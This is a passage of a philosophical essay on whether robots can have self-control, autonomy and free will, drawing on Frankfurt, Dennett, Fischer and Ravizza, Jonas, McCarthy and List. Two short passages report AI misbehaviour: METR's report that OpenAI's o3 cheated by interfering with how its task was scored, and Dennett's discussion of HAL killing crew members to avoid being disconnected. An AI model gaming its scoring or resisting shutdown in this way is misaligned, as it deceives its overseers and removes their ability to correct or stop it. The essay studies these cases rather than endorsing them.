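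Without the rule, the robot attacks. It then observes its own attack and infers, as it would about anyone who knowingly hurt someone, that it meant to do harm. But it also has a record of meaning to help, so its reasoning reaches a contradiction. With the rule, the robot checks whether each action it observes itself performing came from its own intention. The attack did not, so the robot shuts itself down. When there is no virus, the action matches the intention, and the robot treats the wound.

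The check depends on the robot representing itself in the first person. Bello and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, thinking that some shopper was making a mess. He acted only when he realised that he was that shopper. Similarly, a robot might know that a certain robot is attacking someone without representing that it is the attacker. The demonstration consisted of proofs in a formal logic, which the team had not yet verified by machine. The robot in it also perceived everything that happened, which no real robot does.

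This is self-control in a sense, but it is not the opposite of weakness of will. The check detects actions that the robot never intended. When the courier rides on for her bonus, she intends to ride on, so the same check would not detect a fault. To detect one, it would have to compare her action with her judgement of what is best, and it could do that only in an agent whose judgements and intentions sometimes differ. The virus also comes from outside the robot, whereas the courier's desire for the bonus is her own.

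In *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, Bello and Bridewell (2017) complain that AI researchers have narrowed agency to maximising reward, losing touch with how lawyers and others connect agency to accountability. They describe a spectrum of control that leads from standard ways of building agents towards agents that people could hold responsible. As the title suggests, attention is central to it.

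Attention matters in the human cases too. Ian's order to himself works by moving his attention to the shed, and Frog's lumps of fat work by changing what he notices about the cookies. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article describes a leading model in which the brain scores each possible object of attention for the value of attending to it, then attends to the one with the highest score. In its example, Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. The bourbon never enters his mind when he could stop, so he doesn't show weakness of will. A robot that scored its own objects of attention could fail in the same way, but its designers could also make it raise the score of "child near kerb" whenever it was running late.

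### Models that know better

Some AI systems already act against their own written reasoning. Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2, a family of small language models from Google, on simple games. In one, the model repeatedly picks from a set of buttons with different average rewards. A good player tries every button enough times to find the best one. The team told the model to use a standard formula that adds a bonus for buttons it has rarely tried, and to write out its reasoning before choosing.

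The largest model reasoned correctly 87 per cent of the time. But even then, it picked the button that had given the best rewards so far in 58 per cent of cases, and the button it had calculated was best in only 21 per cent. The team called this a knowing-doing gap. Further training that rewarded the models for good choices that followed their own written reasoning narrowed the gap.

The model works out the better option and then takes the one with the more immediate return, which looks a little like weakness of will. A simpler explanation is that training may have given it a strong tendency to repeat whatever has just worked, and a weak connection between the calculation it writes and the choice that follows. A person who works out a new route and then drives the old one out of habit has made a slip rather than given in to a desire. And if the written reasoning has so little effect on what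 the model does, it may not be the model's judgement.

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a different sort of case, in which OpenAI's model o3 cheated on a task by interfering with how it was scored. The researchers asked the model ten times whether this fitted the user's intentions, and its answer was no every time. The model evidently had the information that the user would object, but having that information is different from judging that it ought not to cheat. Similarly, a burglar who knows that the householder would object is weak-willed only if he also thinks that he shouldn't be in the house.

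A better test would check whether a model commits itself to a standard, follows it reliably when it has no incentive to do otherwise, and abandons it only as the reward for doing so grows. Evidence that the model took steps beforehand to prevent this would strengthen the case. "Weak-willed" would then explain the behaviour better than "badly connected". The existing results do show that machines can fail to act on their own correct conclusions, and that training can reduce such failures.

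They also bear on a question that Hakli and Mäkelä raise at the end of their paper. People struggle to do the right thing, feel urges to act against their better knowledge, and are painfully aware of it, and this may be part of why morality matters to them. Robots, by contrast, might be "too indefatigable and consistent to be moral in the full sense". Hakli and Mäkelä offer this as a possibility for future work without arguing for it, but language models, at least, are not that consistent.

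Perfect consistency might not exclude a robot from morality. Aristotle ranked the temperate person, who has no bad desires to resist, above the self-controlled person, who has them and resists them. If after many years the courier no longer feels any urge to speed past children, she needs less self-control, but she hasn't become less moral. A perfectly consistent robot would differ from her if it didn't care about the children, but the absence of a struggle can't show whether it cares.

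### Does it have to feel hard?

Resisting temptation usually feels like hard work, and as far as anyone knows, robots don't feel effort. Someone might conclude that robots can't have self-control, however well they regulate themselves. Sripada's objection to Kennett and Smith gives this conclusion some support, since it relies on the feeling of active striving as evidence that willpower is an action.

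But effort can be evidence of self-control without being part of it, just as sweat is evidence of exertion even though a swimmer can exert herself without visibly sweating. Effort and control also don't always go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article lists getting to work early, marking bad essays and changing a dirty nappy as things that feel hard but that people do under full control. And a person who has practised restraint for years often finds it easy.

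Suppose the courier takes a pill that removes only the feeling of strain. She still wants the bonus, judges that she ought to brake, and brakes because of that judgement. She seems to have controlled herself just as well as before. If the pill also removed her desire for the bonus, she would have nothing to control. So self-control appears to require a real contrary desire, but not a feeling of strain.

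The expected-value model supports the same conclusion, because in that model control has drawbacks whether or not anyone feels them. Strong control might slow a person's thinking or use up attention that she needs for something else. A robot that ran its simulation at every corner would likewise use up time and battery charge.

Someone who thinks feeling is essential can still reply that the courier in the pill example keeps her longing for the bonus, and that longing is a feeling. If a state counts as a desire only when its owner can feel it, a robot without feelings has no temptations, however many evaluators it has. The robot would then differ from the courier in kind, unless engineers could also build feeling. If a desire is only a disposition to act, as in the standard philosophical account that Sripada uses, the robot with two evaluators already has something like competing desires.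 The main thing it lacks is a judgement with enough influence over the rest of its behaviour to favour one of them.

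## Three meanings of autonomy

A robot's ranking of two options can hardly be its own judgement unless the robot is in some sense autonomous. To engineers, an autonomous robot is one that works without an operator. Philosophers usually reserve the word for an agent that can assess its own goals and change them. Some theoretical biologists think autonomy starts with the work any living thing does to keep itself alive. A bacterium does that work but can't assess its goals, and a robot vacuum cleaner neither keeps itself alive nor assesses its goals.

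### Operational autonomy

Operational autonomy is the ability to sense, learn and act without an operator. Hakli and Mäkelä find this meaning in AI research, robotics and press coverage of "autonomous vehicles".

Robot vacuum cleaners have different degrees of autonomy. A simple one drives until it bumps into something, turns, and continues until its battery runs out and somebody takes it to the charger. A better one maps the home, returns to its dock when the battery is low, and later resumes where it stopped. An advanced one also empties its own dustbin and learns that the hall gets dirty on wet days. Suppose the three need 20, 5 and 1 minutes of human attention a week, respectively. The advanced cleaner is then the most autonomous in its own home, although it might get stuck within a minute on thick rugs in another home.

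None of the cleaning robots can decide whether to clean. The advanced cleaner can choose which room to do first, because its makers set the goal of clean floors and left the order open. It can't consider whether the people who live there mind a little dust. Further improvements of the same sort could remove its need for human attention without giving it any choice of goals. By contrast, a person with severe paralysis may need a carer for almost every movement but can still decide how she wants to live. Operational autonomy and self-government therefore differ in kind, since no increase in the first is enough to produce the second.

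One complaint about the engineers' usage is that it is too broad. Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, cites a review by Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo of how researchers use the word "autonomy". They warned that if outward behaviour is enough, even a thermostat may count as autonomous, which "threatens to make the concept of autonomy meaningless".

Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) raise a more serious objection. They think that using human words for technical functions leads people to attribute human values to machines without noticing, and to confuse descriptions with claims about what ought to be. For example, someone might argue that a delivery robot was autonomous when it smashed a bus shelter, so the robot is responsible and the company is not. But the robot was autonomous only in the sense that nobody was steering it, and blaming it requires a different sense of the word.

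Engineers could reply that technical terms often come from everyday ones, and that calling a computer's storage "memory" misleads nobody. This is a fair defence of using "autonomous" in a laboratory, but it is weaker in court or in advertising, where the word can shift blame from one party to another in a way that "memory" can't.

### Desires about desires

Self-government is the ability to assess, endorse and change one's own values and goals. Hakli and Mäkelä quote the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who defines autonomy as a capacity "to reflect critically upon one's first-order preferences and desires", and to identify with them or change them in light of higher-order ones. The courier's desire for her bonus is first-order, while her wish that money had less influence on how she rides is higher-order because it is about another of her desires.

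In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt had made such attitudes central to being a person. He compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and also want to stop. One wants to be moved by her desire to stop. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire moves him. If both take the drug, only the first acts on a desire she would rather not act on. By this standard, a delivery robot whose monitor overrules its planner is at best a wanton, because no part of it has a preference about whether the monitor or the planner should prevail.

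In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) holds that moral responsibility requires higher-order states. HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills members of its spacecraft's crew when they plan to disconnect it. Dennett compares it with Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer that had just beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a game. He credits Deep Blue with that win, and not its chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, because Hsu didn't find the winning moves. He is also willing to attribute beliefs and desires to Deep Blue, as long as they concern the chessboard.

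But Deep Blue could not notice or criticise the settings that guided its search. It avoided exploring the same line of play twice only because its designers had built that policy in. To be responsible, it would need beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, and Dennett thought adding these would be a far bigger project than building Deep Blue. HAL seems to have them already. It reports a suspicion about the mission that it can't get rid of, so it is tracking its own thoughts as well as the ship. Dennett adds that a mind like this can deceive others and itself. HAL may or may not mean it when it declares its enthusiasm for the mission, and he thinks only something capable of insincerity could be sincere.

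His list of requirements does not include emotion. Courts convict cold-blooded murderers, and they consider the murderers' purposes and beliefs, not whether they felt anything.

In 1975 Gary Watson raised what is probably the most damaging objection to Frankfurt's account. Higher-order desires are still desires, so why should the courier's wish to care less about money represent her any better than her desire for the bonus does? Adding a desire about that wish raises the same question. The problem is worse for machines, because higher-order structure is easy to build into them. Suppose one program in a delivery robot stores a number for how much speed matters, and another lowers this number whenever complaints rise above a target. The second program has something like an attitude to the first, but it is just one feedback loop adjusting another, like the loops that could set a robot's distance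 from pedestrians.

Watson's answer was that a person's values, her judgements about what is worth wanting, represent her. This seems right, but it doesn't explain what makes a state in a machine a judgement of worth rather than just another number. One plausible condition is that the state changes when there is good reason for it to change.

### Responding to reasons

Dennett gets close to this condition when he discusses brainwashing as an excuse for HAL. He asks when training becomes brainwashing, and suggests that it depends on whether the agent can still think for himself, meaning that new evidence and rational persuasion can still move him.

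John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a similar idea into a detailed theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that someone is responsible for an act only if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. The mechanism is whatever process actually leads to the act, such as deliberation or habit. To test whether it responds to reasons, one keeps the mechanism the same, imagines different reasons, and asks what the agent would do.

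Responding to reasons has two parts, receptivity and reactivity. An agent is receptive if she recognises reasons, including some moral reasons, in a pattern that others can understand. She is reactive if she acts on them. Fischer and Ravizza require a good deal of receptivity but very little reactivity. The mechanism behind her action need only lead her to act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. They require so little reactivity because people often see a good reason, ignore it, and deserve blame for that.

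Suppose there are ten possible reasons for the courier to stop at a crossing, such as a blind pedestrian or an ambulance. She would recognise nine but act on only four. On this theory she is receptive and reactive enough to be responsible, and others may blame her for riding through in the five cases where she recognised the reason but ignored it.

A collision monitor does badly on this test. It responds to points in a box, so it would stop for a drifting plastic bag, and it would stay stopped even if someone told it that it was blocking an ambulance. A robot that plans with a language model could recognise far more kinds of reason. Engineers could measure this by giving it 200 unfamiliar situations in pairs that differ in one detail. The detail would matter in some pairs, such as whether a pedestrian can see, but not in others, such as the colour of her coat. A receptive robot would change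 its plan only when the detail mattered.

Alfred Mele argues that Fischer and Ravizza require too little reactivity. He imagines a man with agoraphobia so severe that he has not left his house for ten years. The man would not go next door even for his daughter's wedding, but he would run out if the house caught fire. His mechanism reacts to one reason, yet it is hard to believe he is in control of staying at home. The same is true of a robot that recognised every reason to stop but acted only on a fire alarm. Self-government seems to require that a fairly wide range of reasons can change what the agent does. This part of self-government comes in degrees, because the range can be wider or narrower.

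Ownership of the mechanism is harder to test. Fischer and Ravizza think that people acquire it by taking responsibility. A child learns to see that her choices have effects, and to accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. Printing "I accept responsibility" would be weak evidence of ownership, because a robot could do it easily. It would be better evidence if the robot distinguished its own acts from those of a hacker who had seized its motors, changed a habit that had led it to cause damage, and repaired that damage when nobody was checking. Some philosophers would say that the mechanism still wasn't the robot's own because engineers had installed its values. That objection is about the robot's origin, and a robot could pass or fail these tests whatever its origin.

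### The robot that tires of factory work

Hakli and Mäkelä list setting goals, self-control, weakness of will and critical reflection on values as capacities related to autonomy. They describe a man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy after a couple of years of killing, questions what he is doing, and ends up as a peace activist. The story is believable when told about a person, but they ask whether anyone can imagine such a change in a robot, for example one that grows tired of its factory job and takes up mathematics.

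A robot could produce a sentence to that effect, since a language model could copy one from human writing. It could even make the change, because engineers can reward a learning program for finding things that it can't yet predict. After a million identical welds, this robot would get almost no reward from the factory and plenty from mathematics. But its goal would still be novelty after it changed activities, just as the vacuum cleaner's goal is still clean floors when it moves to a dirtier room.

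A self-governing robot would have to change the goal as well. It might notice that it valued a high weld count only because it was first instructed to, find no other reason to value it, and stop valuing it. Engineers could use the following test to find out which kind of robot they had.

| What the engineers do | A robot that only seeks novelty | A robot that has revised its goals |
|---|---|---|
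| Offer a factory job with more variety | Goes back | Goes back only if monotony was its reason for leaving |
| Switch off the reward for novelty | Loses interest in mathematics | Carries on with mathematics |
| Tell it that the factory makes scarce parts for hospital ventilators | Takes no notice | Reconsiders, and may return for a while |
| Show that its stated reason for leaving was a mistake | Takes no notice | Reconsiders |

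No single result would settle whether the robot governs itself. It might carry on with mathematics out of habit, or return to the factory because its training rewards agreeing with engineers. Its explanation of itself would also need testing, since written reasoning can have little influence on choices, as when the language models reasoned correctly in simple games and then chose something else. But if the robot passed many such tests in situations its makers hadn't prepared it for, it would be difficult to say which capacity for self-government it lacked.

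The robot might still lack the right to govern itself. Joel Feinberg, whom Hakli and Mäkelä also cite, distinguished the capacity to govern oneself from actually doing so, from an ideal of character, and from the authority to govern oneself. A prisoner may have the capacity without being free to use it. The factory's owner might have the legal right to send the mathematician back to its welding, but that would not show that its change of mind was fake.

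### Purpose as feedback

The robot's change of goals would matter less if it had no purposes of its own to begin with. In the 1940s, some of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought that certain machines already had purposes of their own. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their account grew out of a wartime device that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

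In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition. They deny that every machine has a purpose in this sense. A roulette wheel is designed to have none, and a clock is useful to its owner, but its hands do not move towards any final state. Someone can fire a gun at a target or at random, so the goal belongs to the shooter, not the gun. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target is, in their terms, intrinsically purposeful, because pursuing the goal is part of how it works. They hold that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the remaining error guides the next correction.

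Rosenblueth and colleagues supported the comparison with evidence from medicine. A person who lifts a glass of water chooses to drink but doesn't choose each muscle movement. If the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is diseased, the person's hand may swing more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. Machines with badly adjusted feedback overshoot in the same way, as the delivery robot did when its steering correction was too strong. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

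The comparison explains well how people steer their movements. It explains purpose itself less well, because the patient still wants a drink however badly his hand swings. People can also pursue things that send no signals. A woman may search her flat all evening for keys she left at work, and feedback from the keys cannot explain what she is looking for.

The philosopher Hans Jonas attacked the cybernetic account in 1952. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs 2022) reconstructs his argument, which starts with a human pilot steering a torpedo. The purpose is clearly the pilot's, and the torpedo is her instrument. If a device that turns signals from the target into movements of the rudder replaces her, Jonas sees no reason to think that the device or the torpedo as a whole has acquired a purpose, and he concludes that the torpedo is still an instrument for someone else's purpose.

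Jonas's explanation is that the torpedo has no needs. An animal has to keep taking in food and air to go on existing, so what happens matters to it. The torpedo, by contrast, destroys itself when it succeeds. A defender of cybernetics could fairly object that replacing the pilot with one simple device doesn't show that no device could have purposes. But Jonas has at least found a gap in the 1943 definition, which specifies what would count as the torpedo reaching its target but not why that would be good for the torpedo.

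### The argument from living things

Jonas thought that science could not explain need, and that people know about it only because they are alive themselves. Later theorists have tried to explain it. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for the way a cell makes its own parts. Its chemical reactions build a membrane, which keeps the chemicals close enough together to react.

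Sachs follows theorists such as Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who give a more exact version, called closure of constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it, as an artery channels blood. In an organism, the constraints depend on one another. The heart drives blood through the arteries, and the blood carries the oxygen that keeps the heart and arteries alive. The organism also has to keep taking in energy and matter from outside. Sachs argues that the mutual dependence of the constraints and this reliance on outside supplies together explain the need Jonas described, and that Jonas was therefore right about cybernetics but wrong about science.

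A delivery robot takes in energy too, but its constraints don't form a closed set. Its frame holds the motor and its wires direct the current, yet none of these parts makes or repairs another. A factory made them and a mechanic replaces them. A candle flame is a harder case because it melts the wax that feeds it, yet few people would credit it with purposes. Defenders of closure exclude it because it lacks several constraints that maintain one another.

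The argument against robots then runs as follows:

1. A system has purposes of its own only if things can go well or badly for it.
2. Things can go well or badly for a system only if its existence depends on its own activity.
3. Its existence depends on its own activity in the right way only if it continually makes and maintains its own parts.
4. No robot does this.
5. So no robot has purposes of its own.

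Ezequiel Di Paolo brought this line of thought into robotics in 2003. He argued that a robot that fails at its task fails only by its designer's standard, but he did not conclude that robotics was hopeless. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks whether habits might sustain themselves in a way that goes beyond the body's survival, and returns to simulated robots that adapt when their view of the world is distorted. In one such design, the connections in a robot's control network change whenever activity in the network leaves set limits, much as the homeostat's did. If a habit keeps itself going by shaping the behaviour that strengthens it, it might set a standard of success that nobody specified.

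Others are less hopeful. In 2024 Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued that an organism must work out which features of its surroundings are relevant to it, and that no algorithm can do this in general. Organisms can, they argued, because they have to produce and maintain themselves. If they are right, a robot that runs on algorithms alone will never be able to do it in general. In *Free Agents* (2023), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell traces purpose to the first living things, which had to act to persist, so some events were good or bad for them. His history explains where purposes came from, but it doesn't by itself show that they could have no other source.

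### Farnsworth's conditions for a free robot

Farnsworth, a biologist, turns the argument into a list of requirements for free will. An agent needs a self with a definite boundary, more than one possible action, and a way of choosing between them that isn't random. It must predict the results of its options with an internal model of itself and judge them by a goal generated inside it. For what he calls deep free will, it also needs at least two levels of choice and goal, one above the other.

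Farnsworth illustrates the levels with a model of a bacterium looking for glucose. It swims in one direction while the glucose concentration is below a threshold, and tumbles at random for a set time once the concentration reaches it. The bacterium pursues a goal but can't change the threshold or the tumbling time, so it has one level. If it could adjust both according to a plan of its own, it would have two. Farnsworth thinks most or all vertebrates probably have at least two. He doesn't require consciousness.

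Farnsworth thinks the obstacle for robots is their boundary rather than their computing. A robot with a planner, a self-model and a program that adjusts the planner's goals could have as many levels as a vertebrate. But he says that while a Mars rover together with its human design team seems to be closed in the right way, the rover alone is not, because people gathered its materials, assembled it, and supplied its program and its goal. On his view it remains a tool, like a very sophisticated hammer. In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) repeats that only organisms have so far shown both closure and a goal of their own, though his earlier paper allows that a synthetic robot might one day do so.

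Farnsworth's treatment of goals makes the conclusion less secure. He accepts that an agent's highest goal always comes from chance, natural selection or design, and never from the agent's free choice, even in people. So the bacterium didn't choose its goal any more than a rover did. The remaining difference is that the bacterium builds the body that stores its goal. That difference is real and, for now, very large, but Farnsworth needs a further reason to think that building one's own body makes a goal one's own. A rover could build its own replacement from Martian iron and still follow, in every detail, a plan that engineers wrote.

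### Robots with needs of their own

One way to answer the argument from living things is to build robots that need something, as Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019. They suggested making robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots would be easy to damage and would detect the damage. Each robot would have the task of keeping its internal states within the limits it needed to survive. Man and Damasio hoped that such robots might develop something equivalent to feelings, which would signal to a robot how well it was doing.

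*Mechanicism and Autonomy* (2007) argues that autonomy could emerge from complex forms of control, especially ones that keep internal conditions stable. It recommends copying allostasis, in which a body adjusts in advance to what it will need. For example, a person's heart may speed up before a race starts. Similarly, a delivery robot could charge fully before a freezing night because it predicts that the cold will drain its battery.

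A follower of Jonas would say that a low battery is not yet a need. When the charge runs out, the robot stands on the pavement until someone collects it, and it then works as well as before. The engineers could change this by making a flat battery permanently erase everything the robot had learned about its streets, its customers and its own body. Its survival as that particular robot would then depend on what it did.

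This robot meets much of the second premise, since something that could reasonably count as its existence depends on its own activity. It fails the third because it doesn't make its own parts. But if an animal has a stake in things because it is in danger of ceasing to exist, it is unclear why making parts is so important. Defenders can reply that the danger has to come from the system's own organisation, and that here an engineer added it and could remove it by installing a backup memory. They would then be relying on the robot's origin as well as its lack of self-maintenance.

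Giving robots needs could also make them less safe around people. A robot that will lose its memory unless it recharges soon has a reason to hurry past a child, while a robot without needs has no such reason. The first robot might then face a conflict much like the courier's, between reaching the charger and slowing down. This conflict is perhaps the best case for saying that a robot has a desire it needs to control.

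### Does self-maintenance matter for control?

Self-maintenance makes a robot's control last longer, but it is not part of that control. Two delivery robots could have the same sensors, programs and brakes, but one repairs itself every night, making new parts as the old ones wear out, while a mechanic does the same work on the other. Both slow for the same child at the same moment, and both can revise their routes and goals for the same reasons. If the mechanic resigned, his robot would break down first, but until then it would control its wheels as well as the other.

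Some of the biologists' own definitions allow this. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (2003) defines behavioural autonomy as keeping essential variables within viable limits through behaviour that regulates itself and is "hierarchically decoupled from metabolic (constructive) processes". An animal needs a working metabolism to stay alive, but its nervous system can steer it left or right without either movement affecting its chemistry. The essential variables still tie this kind of autonomy to survival, but the control takes place at another level.

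Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, find purpose in how an agent handles tensions among its goals and its ways of acting. Their main example is a baby who has repeatedly found a toy in one place and keeps reaching there after watching someone hide it in another. On their account, this is an error by the baby's own standards because her habit of reaching there no longer serves her goal of getting the toy. They are writing about living agents, but if a failure to coordinate habits and goals is enough for error, a robot with enough interdependent goals and habits might also make mistakes by its own standards, even without a metabolism.

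The strongest reply is that the argument from living things is about whether a system has anything to control its actions for, not how well it controls them. On this view, a robot can respond to every reason that people give it and still have no stake in the result, because nothing that happens is good or bad for it. The two repaired robots don't refute this, since neither has to care about the child, the meal or itself.

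Human purposes can nevertheless conflict with self-maintenance. If the courier can avoid the child only by swerving into a parked van, she may judge that she ought to swerve, and do it. A bacterium maintains itself but can't make such a judgement, so being alive is not enough for self-government. Whether being alive is necessary depends on the second premise, that nothing can matter to a system unless its own existence is at stake. The courier's swerve is some evidence against this premise, because the child's safety matters to her even when it conflicts with her own. A defender of the premise can still reply that the courier learned to care about others only because things already mattered to her, whereas nothing matters to a robot at the start.

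## Whether a self-controlling robot could have free will

A robot with no stake in what happens might still choose what to do. John McCarthy thought that useful robots would need free will and that engineers would have to design it into them. *Free Will – Even for Robots* (McCarthy, 2000) begins with the sentence "I can, but I won't", which he thought young children and rather simple computer systems could represent and act on. He was a compatibilist and set praise and blame aside, so he was describing less than the free will that moral responsibility requires.

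McCarthy uses an example to explain what it could mean to say that a robot can do something if determinism is true and the past has already fixed that it won't. Three small machines send one another numbers by fixed rules. Machine 2 keeps a running total, which starts at 0 and never falls. At the first step machine 1 sends it a 2, so the total becomes 2 and will never be 1. If someone cut the wire from machine 1 and sent a 1 down it instead, the total would be 1. Machine 1 can therefore make the total 1, but won't. Machine 3 can't, because machine 1 sends the 2 whatever machine 3 sends.

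On this definition, a machine can bring something about if some series of outputs from its position would do so, whatever rule actually determines its outputs. The answer depends on which outputs one imagines replacing. If one replaces the movements of a man's joints, he can jump over a building, since some series of movements would get him over it. If one replaces only the nerve signals to his muscles, he can't, though it still follows that anyone can ride a unicycle. McCarthy thought that people use several of these meanings of "can" and need not pick one. The delivery robot likewise could have hit the child if one replaces the commands to its wheels, but not if one replaces only its planner's requests, because the collision monitor would have overridden them.

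### Greedy John

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, reduced choice to two formulas. They use the expression Result(a, s), which stands for the situation that would follow if the agent did action a in situation s. The agent here has two possible actions, a1 and a2. With the notation slightly tidied, the formulas are

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)), otherwise a2

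The actor does whichever action it chooses. It chooses a1 if it prefers the situation a1 would lead to, and a2 otherwise.

His example is a man called greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. Action A1 would leave him with $2 million and A2 with $1 million. John compares the two results and does A1 because he prefers having $2 million. If the amounts were reversed, he would do A2. Nothing here is random, and anyone who knew the amounts and John's preference could predict what he would do.

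Yet John's procedure contains a theory with more than one possible future. The facts about Result describe what would follow from A1 and from A2, but only the formula for Choose determines which of them John does. If determinism is true, the future in which John has $1 million was never going to happen, but he had to represent it in order to reject it. McCarthy adds that these futures are rough descriptions in the agent's own terms, not complete states of the world. He thinks people feel they have free will because they can observe themselves after they have identified their options but before they pick one.

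By this standard, a pavement robot's collision monitor has no free will, because it commands a stop when it finds four points in a box, without comparing possible actions. Winfield's consequence engine does much better, because it simulates actions and scores them. Greedy John follows the same procedure with fewer options and a different preference.

McCarthy points out that practice often replaces the comparison of consequences with an automatic reaction, and he doesn't count automatic reactions as exercises of free will. This is awkward when the theory is applied to people, because a courier who rides through red lights out of habit, without considering whether to stop, can surely be at fault. The natural repair is to say that she has free will as long as she could compare the consequences, even if she doesn't at this light.

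### Why a look-up table doesn't choose

A noughts and crosses program can choose its move by comparing the positions that different moves would lead to. The game is so small that a programmer could instead list the right move for every position in a table. The two programs would play identically, but for McCarthy only the one that compares has free will, because the other never considers more than one move. He gives a real example from chess, where Ken Thompson's programs played endgames with five or fewer pieces from tables, whereas programs for the full game have to look ahead. Tables now cover seven pieces, but the full game has far too many positions to list.

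On this theory, free will depends on a system's structure and not only on its behaviour. That seems right for a lookup table that engineers filled in, since they did any comparing. It is less convincing for a robot that spends the night simulating thousands of street crossings, stores the best action for each, and looks these actions up the next day. The strict theory implies that this robot has free will only at night, although its actions by day follow from comparisons it made itself.

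McCarthy imagined an experiment to tell from the outside whether an ape compares the consequences of its actions. The ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles, each set to deflect it one way or the other, and ends up with the ape or with a rival. The baffles can be set in 64 combinations. If the ape learned on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without more trial and error, it would probably be working out the bounces in its head, because guessing would get only about 16 right. Engineers can look inside a robot, but a trained neural network may be so hard to interpret that they need a test like the ape's. Success would be weaker evidence of simulation in a network, because networks are good at finding shortcuts that work on new cases without simulating anything.

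McCarthy agreed with Dennett that free will evolved and is compatible with determinism, but disagreed that it requires a complex system. He thought Greedy John may be about as simple as an agent with free will could be. Dennett also put more emphasis on how evolution lets organisms avoid harm. If a species that keeps getting hit in the eye evolves a blink reflex, many injuries become avoidable. A blink doesn't involve free will in McCarthy's sense, and Dennett told him by email that it involves no significant free will in Dennett's sense either. But an animal does exercise free will in McCarthy's sense when it weighs the risk to its eyes before deciding whether to push through some bushes.

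McCarthy is right that a simple comparison is still a comparison, but greedy John responds to only one kind of reason. He would take the $2 million even if it came from robbing a hospital, and he can't ask himself whether he cares too much about money. Complexity matters for free will because it widens the range of reasons that can affect a choice, and responsibility depends on that range. The philosopher Aaron Sloman had argued in the 1980s that there is no single line between free and unfree agents, only many differences in design, such as whether an agent can store and compare several motives at once. McCarthy also treats free will as a matter of degree, attributing none to a car, a little to a chess program and a great deal to a person.

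A chess program scores its moves one by one, but a person can also consider her options as a set and decide that there are too few. McCarthy calls one situation at least as free as another if every result achievable by a single action in the second is also achievable by a single action in the first. A robot with this concept of freedom might charge its battery just to keep more routes open. People sometimes want fewer options, as when they promise to stay married until death. McCarthy couldn't yet formalise when limiting one's options makes sense, but thought it might involve fear that one's preferences will change.

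### List's three conditions

Christian List asks for more than a comparison of consequences. In the version of his paper accepted by the journal *Synthese*, List holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
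- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

He defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target or a ranking of outcomes, so neither definition excludes a robot.

A mental state causally controls an action only if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. Suppose a delivery robot stops because it represents a child ahead and has the goal of not hitting anyone. It would have driven on without that representation, and with it would also have stopped in light rain or on the next street. The exact pattern of voltages in the robot's processor fails the first condition, because the robot would still have stopped if one voltage had been slightly different. The representation of the child is therefore the better candidate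 for what controlled the stop.

The condition that a free agent must have alternative possibilities is harder to reconcile with a deterministic program. Some compatibilists drop it, citing Martin Luther, who reportedly told the authorities that he could do no other, though his stand looks like a free choice. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List keeps the condition and argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which one describes it.

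Suppose a robot at a junction could be in any of four detailed electronic states, A, B, C or D, and that all four count as "late, half charged and looking for the quickest route". The program's fixed rules make the robot turn left if it is in A or B, and right if it is in C or D. Only one turn is possible given the robot's detailed state, but both are possible given only its beliefs and goals. List holds that choice belongs to the level of beliefs and goals, and that it doesn't matter if the level below is deterministic.

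But a die in a cup is open in the same way. A description of the cup and the shake leaves six results possible, although the exact motion fixes one. This openness matters to free will only if the system is also an agent. Even then, details below the level of the robot's beliefs and goals settled which way it turned at the junction, which makes the turn look more like luck than choice. List's account works better for Luther, whose values explain which option he took, but it is then less clear in what sense he could have taken the other with those same values. List answers that explanations of choice presuppose options. For example, an economist who explains why a shopper bought tea has to assume that the shopper could have bought coffee.

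### Why the thermostat fails and the chess program may not

A thermostat can be fully described as a switch that closes below a certain temperature, but one can also describe it as believing that the room is cold and wanting it warmer. List therefore proposes crediting a system with free will only if explaining it as an agent that makes choices is clearly better than explaining it some other way. In a draft from late 2024, List set a higher standard, requiring the explanation to be indispensable.

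He excludes the chess computer for the same reason. One can describe it as picking the best move, or simply as following a rule that assigns one next position to each position. McCarthy includes the computer because it compares moves, regardless of what anyone needs to explain its behavior.

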